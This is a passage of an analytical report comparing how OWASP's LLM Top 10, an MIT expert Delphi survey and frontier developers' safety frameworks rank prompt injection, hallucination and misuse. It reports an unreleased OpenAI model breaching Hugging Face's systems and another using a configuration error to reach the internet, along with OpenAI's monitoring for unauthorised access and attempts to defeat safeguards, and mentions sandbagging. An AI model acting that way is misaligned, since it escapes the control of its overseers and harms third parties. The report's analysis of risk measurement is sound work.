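OWASP attributes the gap between votes and recorded incidents for injection to a "defense effect". Its document, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, says that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the low count reflects companies' efforts to prevent attacks and understates the danger.

The argument resembles a familiar one about fire. A city with few fires may have excellent fire prevention, and it would be foolish to close the fire stations because of the low number. But a city can also have few fires because it is built of stone. A low count of injections has several possible causes too, since a case enters the count only if somebody attempts an injection, the attempt succeeds, somebody notices and reports it, and the classifier labels it as injection. In short,

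recorded injections = attempts × success rate × share recorded as injection

The next table shows three invented situations with the same number of records.

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Share recorded as injection | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Few attackers | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Poor detection | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

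OWASP attributes the low count of successful injection attacks to strong defences. If the count is low because there are few attackers, injection deserves a lower rank for now, though that could change quickly once attackers take an interest. If it is low because detection is poor, the true number of successes could be a hundred times higher, which would mean the defences are failing.

Counting attempted attacks could help show whether incidents are rare because defences are strong or because few people attack. Researchers could set up decoy assistants with fake customer data and no special protection, then count the attacks. If hardly anyone attacked the decoys for a year, strong defences would look doubtful as the explanation. Companies' logs of blocked messages would also help, although filters block some innocent messages too.

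Another test would compare companies with strong and weak defences. If OWASP is right, the weakly defended ones should suffer more successful injections per deployed assistant. But companies with strong defences are probably also better at noticing attacks, so they could report more of them even if they suffer fewer. A fairer test would follow companies that introduce a new defence in some departments before others, with the same monitoring in every department.

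A company can measure detection by planting harmless test injections in its own documents and counting how many its staff report. If they report 2 out of 100, each report of a real injection may represent about 50 successful ones.

The public contests and automated attacks on current models already rule out the explanation that injection never works, but they don't measure how many people try it on real companies.

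OWASP's explanation fits poorly with the list's history. Injection also ranked first on the project's original list, when the risks were purely theoretical, as Wilson told ReversingLabs. Practitioners evidently didn't need incidents, or a theory about missing incidents, to rank it first. Their better reason is that models can't reliably tell instructions from data. Every defence therefore lowers the probability of an attack without bringing it to zero, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo says in the same article. This argument rests on how the models are designed, so it would hold whether the incident count was high or low.

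Wilson also said that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Defences could still be keeping the incident count down if companies mostly limit what a fooled model can do. An injection that succeeds but reaches nothing valuable may never become a public incident, so there may be many successful injections even when defences are preventing damage.

Companies have spent heavily for decades on preventing data leaks, yet for sensitive information disclosure the incidents match the vote. This is another problem for the idea that spending on defence keeps injection out of the incident record, since it should keep leaks out too. The reason may be that many countries require companies to report leaks of personal data, while an injection that leaks nothing usually stays private. Much of the difference between the two categories would then come from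 low reporting of injection rather than strong defences against it.

Even if OWASP is right, its argument doesn't justify ranking the risk first for every company. Risk analysts distinguish the risk before any protection from the risk that remains after it. A company with effective defences has reason to keep paying for them, but its next $50,000 may do more good elsewhere. A company that has just connected an unprotected agent to its email has more reason to spend that money on defences, because the low public incident count comes partly from companies that already have them.

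The defence effect is also too easy to apply after the fact, because OWASP reads the low incident count as proof of defensive effort but could have cited a high count as proof of danger. Until somebody measures attempts or detection, the count is weak evidence either way.

### What the incident count measures

How a record is labelled may explain part of both disagreements. A diagram in the 2026 document arranges the ten risks by their role in an attack. Eric describes three rings, with entry points on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and final effects at the centre. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), prompt injection is an entry point and misinformation is a final effect.

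A single incident can fit several OWASP categories. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, an assistant with overly broad permissions follows it, and customer records leak. This involves prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. The company knows that its records are on the internet, but it may never learn how the attacker got in. If OWASP gave each incident record one category, many such cases would count as disclosure, and injection would look rare because people report effects more readily than causes. OWASP could check this by counting each incident under every category that fits and seeing how far injection rises.

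Combining records from vulnerability databases and harm databases causes another problem, because the ranking depends on how many records come from each. A vulnerability database normally lists software flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them, while a harm database lists events that hurt somebody. A flaw in a widely used component may be a single record even if it exposes thousands of companies. A hallucination rarely gets an entry in a vulnerability database because there is no specific defect to repair.

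Suppose 20% of vulnerability records concern injection and 1% concern misinformation, while among harm records the shares are 1% and 40%. With these invented shares, the same two databases can give opposite rankings:

| Category | 5,000 vulnerability records, 1,000 harm records | 1,000 vulnerability records, 5,000 harm records |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1,010 | 250 |
| Misinformation | 450 | 2,010 |

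Ranking each database separately would avoid this. A reader could then distinguish how often software has a certain flaw from how often a certain failure hurts people.

Counting incidents also ignores severity, so it can rank many minor errors above a few severe breaches. Mend.io's article says the incidents show that the most expensive failures involve no attacker, but the reported ranking measures how often failures occur and doesn't support a claim about cost. Practitioners who vote on what matters most can take severity into account, so some of their disagreement with the count may not be a mistake.

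Incident counts also tend to be higher where people check for errors. Charlotin's list of court cases had 1,455 entries in May 2026. If a harm database included them all, they would equal more than a fifth of the 6,639 records that OWASP sorted. Courts publish their decisions, and the opposing lawyer has a reason to look up every citation. Nobody publishes a list of the wrong answers that models gave to people planning a diet or preparing a tax return, so the count of misinformation may be too low as well as skewed toward settings where errors are checked.

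New laws can change the number of recorded incidents without changing the risk. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when attackers exploit a vulnerability in a product. Constantin notes that the act covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. If these warnings later reach public databases, the number of recorded attacks will rise, while no similar rule will add to the number of recorded hallucinations.

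### Deliberate falsehoods in the misinformation count

OWASP's definition of misinformation is broader than hallucination. As Infosecurity Magazine reports it, the definition covers the output and its influence but doesn't mention intent. The causes it lists, such as hallucination, ambiguous prompts and biased data, are mostly accidental. But a propaganda article that someone asked a model to write is also misleading and credible, so a classifier that compares records with the definition could count it as misinformation. This report would call that misuse. An injected instruction that makes an assistant inaccurate, as in one of the scored examples for AIVSS, would be an attack.

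This could change the ranking considerably. Suppose misinformation ranks second by incidents with 900 records, 40% of them deliberate, and four other categories have between 600 and 800 records each. Without the deliberate cases, misinformation has 540 records and falls to sixth. In the earlier example, its weighted rank at a 75% vote then worsens from 7.25 to 8.25. Misinformation would overtake injection only if the weight of the vote fell below about 38%, compared with 53% before.

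A modest sample would be enough to estimate what share of the misinformation records are deliberate. If two people read 300 randomly chosen records and found that 40% were deliberate, the true share would probably be between 34% and 46%. Without such a check, the high incident rank is good evidence that false output appears often in the records, but weaker evidence that unintended false output does.

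OWASP has sorted misuse into these categories before. Claw Times describes a separate OWASP report on exploits from 1 January to 11 April 2026, which maps each of eight major incidents to both the 2025 Top 10 and a second list for agents. In one incident, attackers used Claude to automate reconnaissance and write exploits against Mexican government agencies, which was misuse of a model rather than a flaw in an application built on one.

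The exploit report is also a useful contrast to the larger collection, because it selects a few serious cases by hand.

| Record | What gets in | What its size can't show |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 2026 collection | 7,714 records of vulnerabilities and AI harms | How serious each case was |
| OWASP's exploit report | Eight major security incidents in just over three months | How common ordinary errors are |
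| Charlotin's list | Court decisions about hallucinated material | How common attacks are |

The exploit report suggests that attackers are the main problem and Charlotin's list suggests that hallucination is, because of how their compilers chose the cases. OWASP's larger collection has a wider selection rule, which makes it better for comparing risks, but the mix of databases it draws on still affects the result.

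### Excessive agency, where the vote and the incidents agree

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, the biggest climb near the top of the list, and both practitioner votes and incident records supported the move. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incidents match most clearly.

The third-place entry includes some of the harm from hallucination. An agent with permission to delete files may do so because an attacker told it to, or because it hallucinated that a backup exists. Manjesh S. lists both confabulation and prompt injection among the triggers. A company that judges the risk of hallucination only by the seventh-place entry therefore overlooks these cases.

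OWASP's boundaries make the overlap harder to sort out. The project's leaders say the list covers models as components of applications, and that risks from a model with tools, memory and downstream consequences belong on the separate list for agents. Yet Help Net Security reports that they justify misinformation's higher rank by pointing out that model output now drives tool calls, authorises actions and coordinates agents. The risk of an agent acting on false information could therefore be listed under misinformation, under excessive agency or on the list for agents.

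The overlap is partly good news for operators, because limiting an agent's powers helps whatever the trigger. Wilson recommends read-only tools in place of general connections, requests that carry only the user's own permissions, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects in ReversingLabs that restricting an agent also restricts its ability to find and repair security gaps. He prefers systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. His objection has some force for agents that maintain software, but an agent can't undo a payment or recall an email after it detects a mistake, so human approval still makes sense for those actions.

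Limiting permissions does little when the harm comes from a person believing a false answer. Eric observes that a summariser can invent a passage without any permissions or tools, and that someone only has to trust the passage for it to cause harm. For such cases, OWASP advises basing answers on current, authoritative sources and verifying claims before anyone acts on them.

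## What experts and organisations rank highest

The practitioners who voted on OWASP's ranking put prompt injection first and wrong output near the bottom. A broader group of experts estimated how much harm each AI risk could do worldwide, and ranked false information above attacks on AI systems. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced the result on 3 June. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks.

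### How the study worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, which collects expert opinions in several rounds. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could add their reasons. In October they saw how the whole group had answered, read anonymous comments and could change their ratings. They did this again in November, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, and the comments help experts who have misread a definition. However, the method can also produce agreement simply because people move towards the average they have just seen.

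For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between late 2025 and late 2030. MIT FutureTech defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Below $10,000 | At most moderately offensive |
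| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Harmful misinformation affecting thousands |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Incitement to violence affecting thousands |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass radicalisation |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global breakdown of truth and trust |

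If a risk could do several kinds of harm, the experts had to rate it by the most severe one. False information could therefore count as catastrophic because it destroyed public trust in facts, even if nobody died.

The researchers then calculated a mean severity for each risk. As MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, this is an average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities:

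mean severity = 1 × P(negligible) + 2 × P(minor) + 3 × P(substantial) + 4 × P(severe) + 5 × P(catastrophic)

### False information against misuse and attack

The experts made every estimate twice. "Business as usual" assumes that companies and governments keep their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes that they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Seven of the 24 categories come close to hallucination, misuse or attack:

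| Category | Closest kind of risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| False information | Hallucination | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% |
| Disinformation and influence | Misuse | 96 | At most 3.44 | – | 5% to 10% |
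| Fraud and scams | Misuse | 93 | At most 3.44 | – | 5% to 10% |
| Loss of privacy | Partly data extraction | 106 | At most 3.44 | – | 5% to 10% |
| Security vulnerabilities | Attack | 103 | At most 3.44 | – | 5% to 10% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Partly hallucination | 127 | At most 3.44 | – | 5% to 10% |

The limits for the last five categories come from the study's overall results. False information had the fifth-highest mean severity, so no category outside the top five can exceed 3.44. With mitigation, only five risks stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe, and none fell below 5%. The charts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* show each risk's full distribution.

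The 7% figure for false information comes from a trade press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The figure fits within the study's limits but calls for some caution, because the article wrongly names fraud as the experts' most common top concern, when it was weapons and cyberattacks.

False information ranks just below weapons and cyberattacks by mean severity, and above fraud, disinformation, privacy loss and attacks on AI systems. The differences may be tiny, however. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) also scored 3.49, and power centralisation scored 3.47. The top five therefore fall within 0.05 points of each other on a five-level scale, and the sixth risk could be only 0.01 points behind.

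The worst outcomes also differ greatly, which mean severity does not show. The next table gives two invented distributions that match the published means and, after rounding, the published chances of catastrophe.

| Level | False information | Weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 3% | 3% |
| Minor | 13% | 18% |
| Substantial | 34% | 27% |
| Severe | 37% | 31% |
| Catastrophic | 13% | 21% |
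| Mean severity | 3.44 | 3.49 |

In this example, false information is more likely to do severe harm, which almost makes up for its smaller chance of catastrophe. But moving from severe to catastrophic adds only one point to the severity number, while the minimum financial loss rises from $100 million to $100 billion. If every outcome cost the minimum for its level, the expected loss would be about $13 billion for false information and $21 billion for weapons and cyberattacks. A 1.5% gap in mean severity would then correspond to a gap of about 60% in expected loss, nearly all of it from the catastrophic level.

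The 95% intervals for the estimates of catastrophe run from 8.9% to 18.1% for false information and from 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks. These intervals reflect how much the experts' answers varied, but they don't account for the possibility that the experts as a group are wrong.

### How much of the category is hallucination

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines false information as "AI systems that inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information", which can mislead people and cause them physical, emotional or material harm. The word "inadvertently" means the definition covers hallucination but not a false article that a propagandist requests from a model, which the taxonomy puts under disinformation.

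The definition is broader than hallucination in one respect, because it includes systems that spread falsehoods they didn't generate, such as a recommendation system that shows a false rumour to millions of people. The experts gave one rating for generating and spreading falsehoods together, so it is unclear how much of the 12.8% they would attribute to hallucination alone.

The category also leaves out some of the harm from hallucination, so its fifth place is not the rank of hallucination as a whole. If an agent deletes files based on false information it generated, it has misled no human, so the mistake fits better under lack of capability or robustness. The harm to a patient who follows a chatbot's wrong advice instead of calling a doctor could fall under overreliance and unsafe use, which ranked 20th by severity.

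Some accounts of the study also don't clearly separate accidental falsehoods from deliberate ones. MIT Sloan describes the risk as "the creation and dissemination of sophisticated false information", which sounds deliberate, and PPC Land explicitly says it includes deliberate falsehoods. Experts who read the category this way would have rated some kinds of misuse together with hallucination.

The category "weapons and cyberattacks" also covers very different cases, from a state's autonomous weapons to a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot. Few of these cases concern a company whose assistant answers questions about refunds. The risk that someone hijacks that assistant belongs under security vulnerabilities, which ranked below false information. The study therefore supports prioritising the gravest kinds of misuse, but it doesn't support putting prompt injection first.

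### What assumed mitigation does to the ranking

False information is among the five most severe risks under business as usual, ranked by mean severity. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* also lists the five risks that stay above a 10% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. False information isn't on that second list, but because the lists use different measures, its absence doesn't show that the experts consider it easier to control.

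The effect of mitigation is clearer if the measure stays the same:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigation | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
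| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |

Even under business as usual, with no mitigation assumed, false information ranked eighth at best by likelihood of being catastrophic. The six risks above it in the table were more likely to be catastrophic, and so was governance failure, at 14%.

The experts expected mitigation to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 45% for false information and by 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, which is no real difference given that the figures are rounded. The chance for false information ends up below 10% mainly because it started lower. The expected benefit varies more for other risks. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls from 16.6% to 7%, while the chance from environmental harm starts at almost the same level but falls only from 17% to 12%.

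Mitigation could also change the ranking by mean severity. Each risk's mean fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and weapons had been only 0.05 ahead of false information. If the mean fell by 0.50 for weapons and 0.40 for false information, false information would rank higher, at 3.04 against 2.99.

The researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence because they feared a detailed scenario, such as a fixed share of national income, would influence the answers. One expert may therefore have imagined better testing by developers, while another imagined new laws. The experts also didn't estimate what any measure would cost, so a company can't use the reductions to decide where to spend its money most effectively.

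### Doubts about the probabilities

The researchers caution that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not measured frequencies. The experts disagreed most about the likelihood of the most serious harms, which have few or no precedents. Specialists in a particular danger also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. This study may have strengthened that tendency, because experts rated only risks in their own fields and some had volunteered to take part.

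The Delphi study's probabilities are hard to compare with those from earlier forecasting tournaments, which put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. One of those tournaments counted only events that killed at least 800 million people. The Delphi study's threshold is a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm to society, so its probabilities should be higher, but it is impossible to say how much higher without asking both groups the same question.

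Ratings of false information depend heavily on how experts interpret the wording of the harm levels. Suppose false answers cost each of a billion people $20 a year in wasted purchases and missed deadlines. The total over five years would be $100 billion, which meets the financial threshold for catastrophe even though no single event was serious. An expert who adds up small losses could reasonably give false information a high chance of catastrophe, while one who looks for a single disaster could give it almost none. Experts were asked how likely each level of harm was over five years, which allows both readings.

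The researchers raised the lower limit for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion in a pilot test to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. That left a gap, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to choose a level that didn't fit. Harms on the same level may also differ in severity. A worldwide loss of democracy is on the same level as a million deaths, though the researchers say it might be closer to 100 million.

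In a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asks how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, AI may not have increased the risks, and may only be associated with them because people now use it in nearly everything. AI is responsible only for the increase in risk, as with counterfactual uplift in misuse, so an expert who counted every cyberattack that involved AI would give too high a figure. One of the study's participants raised a similar question about a different risk, asking whether to estimate the total harm or the difference from a world without AI.

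MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warn against adding the risks together, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed virus, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%, but this calculation assumes that the risks are independent.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative argues that most established risk management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That argument would be strong if the 10% came from failure records or engineering models, as it might for a dam. These estimates show that many informed people are worried enough to justify better evidence and precautions, but not that AI exceeds a limit set for dams.

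The order of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, since a general tendency to exaggerate would raise all of them. But the order depends on the question. The researchers also asked all 272 experts, whatever their field, to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, then power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. False information wasn't in the top five. Overreliance came eighth, although it had ranked 20th by severity.

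Disinformation therefore ranks above false information as a concern, but not by mean severity. One possible reason is that deliberate deception comes to mind more readily than accidental error. Another is that only 71 specialists rated the severity of false information, and they may worry about it more than the other experts do. The experts also didn't agree much on the leading concern, weapons and cyberattacks, which nearly three quarters of them left out of their three choices.

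### Why experience puts hallucination higher

TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* notes that the threshold for catastrophe led the experts to look beyond familiar concerns such as hallucinations and isolated security incidents. These are the problems ordinary companies experience, so a survey of what has already gone wrong at companies will tend to rank hallucinations near the top, even if respondents fear a cyberattack more.

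In a hypothetical survey, 1,000 companies report what happened to them in the past year:

| Event | Companies affected | Average cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly false answers | 300 | $20,000 | $6 million |
| Fraud using generated messages | 50 | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Data breach through an AI assistant | 2 | $20 million | $40 million |

False answers rank first by the number of companies affected and last by total cost. The ranking by cost could easily change because it depends on two breaches. If the surveyed companies together average two breaches a year over the long run, there is a 14% chance that they have none in a given year, and the survey would then show no cost from breaches. In a survey of 100 such companies, the chance of finding no breaches would be 82%.

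Such a survey can't record a catastrophe until one has happened. Even if the experts' 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks were right and the risk were spread evenly over the five years, each year would have a 95% chance of passing without a catastrophe. A year without one is therefore almost no evidence against the estimate, though it can't support it either.

A yes-or-no question about experience also doesn't distinguish one false answer from ten thousand. Nearly every company that uses a language model will have received a false answer, so the share that says yes depends heavily on how many noticed one and thought it worth mentioning. Asking for the number of incidents and the cost of the worst one would make the replies much more useful.

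Companies also mainly see the harm that reaches them. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about a visa and the customer misses a flight, the company may never hear about it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the experts considered users and the affected public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and held developers of general-purpose models and governments most responsible for reducing them. A survey of managers misses much of what users and the public experience.

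Which risks companies protect themselves against is a separate question from which risks they rank highest. A survey might find that 70% of companies take measures against data breaches and 40% against false answers, even though far more have experienced false answers than breaches. The companies could be neglecting a common problem, or they could be right that a breach would cost them more. To find out, researchers would have to ask whether each measure was in place before the incident and what the incident cost.

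The choice may also depend on who makes it. TechTarget reports that security teams are taking on AI governance in many organisations, while broader responsible AI work often has no clear owner or has lost priority. Security threats also fit existing rules and have an obvious owner. A wrong answer about a refund may be the responsibility of customer service, the legal department or the team that built the assistant, so each can assume another is dealing with it.

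The researchers plan to examine whether organisations respond to AI risks in proportion to the experts' concern, using public documents from influential developers and large companies. These documents can show which risks a company acknowledges and what it promises to do, but they will provide less information about how many false answers its staff catch or how much it spends on checking.

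## Severity thresholds in frontier and legal frameworks

The experts in the Delphi study scored all 24 risks, so every risk had a rank. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, mostly use a threshold instead. They decide which dangers are grave enough to justify holding back a model, and leave the rest to their ordinary safety work. Hallucination falls below that threshold, so the rules for those dangers don't apply to it, but this doesn't mean the developers rank it last.

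### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing way of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it could create a new way of causing severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical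 if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The table applies them to hallucination, cyber misuse and prompt injection. OpenAI already tracks cyber capabilities, but the assessments of hallucination and prompt injection are inferences from the wording of the criteria.

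| Criterion | Requirement | Hallucination | Cyber misuse | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Yes, through a powerful agent or very many users | Yes | Yes, through an agent with wide access |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Doubtful | Yes | Partly |
| Severe | A plausible threat that would cause severe harm | Only if small harms count together | Yes | Only with wide access |
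| Net new | An outcome that existing tools, such as those of 2021, couldn't produce at that scale or cost, or for that actor | Doubtful | Yes | Partly |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Usually not | Yes | Often |

Hallucination is a poor fit for any of the criteria because they apply to capabilities, and hallucination is a failure. OpenAI's thresholds mark when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous, but a weak model can hallucinate as much as a strong one, or more. Susceptibility to prompt injection is also a weakness rather than a capability.

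If we set that problem aside, hallucination meets the plausibility criterion, because an agent that runs part of an electricity grid could invent a reading and switch off the wrong lines. Measurability is harder to establish, because researchers can measure a hallucination rate but can infer little about severe harm from the rate alone. Injection tests have a similar limitation, since the damage depends on what the agent can access. Tests of hacking ability are more informative, because breaking into a well-protected system is most of what a cyberattacker needs to do.

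Whether a failure meets the severity criterion depends on what counts as a single harm. The customer-service company in the earlier example lost $500 per error and $182,500 a year. About 1.1 million such companies would together reach the $200 billion threshold in a year. That many companies is conceivable, but a single error is far below the threshold. The $20 million breach is also far below it and would have to happen 10,000 times to reach it. An injection could meet the criterion if it hijacked a widely used agent in thousands of companies at once, or an agent that controlled something critical.

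"Net new" refers to the outcome, not the method. Prompt injection is a new method because it needs a language model to attack, but thieves were stealing customer databases long before 2021. Bad medical advice was also easy to find then, although no single source gave personalised answers to hundreds of millions of people. Cyber misuse counts as net new because OpenAI also considers scale, cost and the type of attacker, so a lone amateur doing what once took a skilled team is a new outcome.

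This criterion resembles counterfactual uplift, but its example baseline is 2021. A model could therefore meet it without adding anything to what a rival's model already offers. That baseline suits a developer that wants to know what frontier AI as a whole has made possible, but it would be a poor way to estimate how much harm one more model causes.

The fifth criterion is the main one that excludes hallucination. Thousands of wrong answers spread over a year cause harm gradually, so the developer can correct the model in the meantime. A single wrong dose can harm a patient irreversibly, but "severe" here means thousands of victims. By contrast, nobody can recall leaked data once others have copied it.

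In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named threats that meet every criterion. His example is persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the framework in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, saying it would instead handle it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The only technical reason he could identify for the move was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He argues that developers should track risks long before they become problems, and that a high bar delays this.

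The objection is stronger for persuasion than for hallucination. A developer might not notice that a model had shifted public opinion until it was too late, whereas companies can already check for hallucinations by sampling their models' answers. But the same criterion excludes both because of how the harm occurs, regardless of its total size.

OpenAI has a second tier, called research categories, for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria. These include nuclear threats, the ability to act for long periods without human direction, and sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test. Hallucination and prompt injection aren't in this tier either.

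### What changed after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The usual term for this is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something its developers didn't intend. The incident doesn't fit any of the three kinds of risk in this report, because nobody had hijacked the model or was misusing it to harm Hugging Face, and the harm came more from what the model did than from anything false it wrote.

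OpenAI changed its practices more than its criteria. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in some training, stronger isolation for code that models write, and wider monitoring. Before the incident, OpenAI had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools, but it now does so for its more capable models. Automated investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

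More changes followed in the autumn:

| Date | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September to 1 October | A pause in training and testing the most capable models, after one used a configuration error to get limited internet access | EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) |
| 29 September | Guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on rewards | The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* |
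| 18 November | A description of the safety reviews a model must pass before each new stage, from research to staff use to public release | OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* |

None of this adds a category for hallucination. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that the company doesn't describe its changes as solely a response to the breach. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed the same three categories. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra High for self-improvement.

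The boundary between deliberate and accidental harm has moved a little, however. The passages thezvi quotes describe safeguards against misuse and also against "unauthorized actions by models during otherwise legitimate work". A monitor that looks for destructive actions could stop an agent from deleting files whether the cause was misalignment, hijacking or a hallucinated backup. Rules written for other dangers may therefore provide some protection against the effects of hallucination.

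OpenAI can still release a model that it rates Critical, but the 2025 framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI published the system card two days later and released the model with stronger safeguards.

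### Where hallucination and prompt injection appear instead

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection and hallucination outside its preparedness assessment. Prompt injection comes under robustness, next to jailbreaks, and hallucination has its own section after health. The preparedness assessment begins about fifty pages later. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, also has separate entries for the two.

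If a model crosses a cyber threshold, OpenAI must take the steps set out in its framework. The framework sets no threshold for a rise in hallucinations or successful prompt injections. OpenAI might still delay a model after such a rise, because customers would complain, but the framework doesn't require it to.

OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison doesn't show whether either model is safe enough for an agent that can make payments.

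The hallucination section has one subsection, which covers the model's performance on cases that users flagged. These cases are realistic because they come from actual use, but they leave out errors that nobody noticed. If users catch invented film titles but miss invented drug interactions, a test built on their complaints will mostly measure how often the model invents film titles. The model's score could then improve while it kept making its most dangerous errors just as often.

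The card also covers some false statements outside its section on hallucination. OpenAI lists a test with a broken search tool under deception, in the alignment section. If a model can't search and invents results, this counts as deception when the model has information that the search failed and conceals it, and as hallucination otherwise. Users get the same false results either way, so anyone who wants to know how often Astra misinforms them has to read both sections.

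### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025, a few months after OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework. The two companies were assessing similar technology, so the choice of criteria affects which risks qualify. Neither company has a threshold for hallucination.

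METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that developers intend to test models in ways that don't underestimate their full capabilities. Testers therefore try to get the most dangerous performance a model can give, as a determined attacker would. To assess hallucination, they would instead need to measure how often the model fails when ordinary people ask ordinary questions, and a search for the worst case won't produce that figure.

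### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the products and services built on a model. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025.

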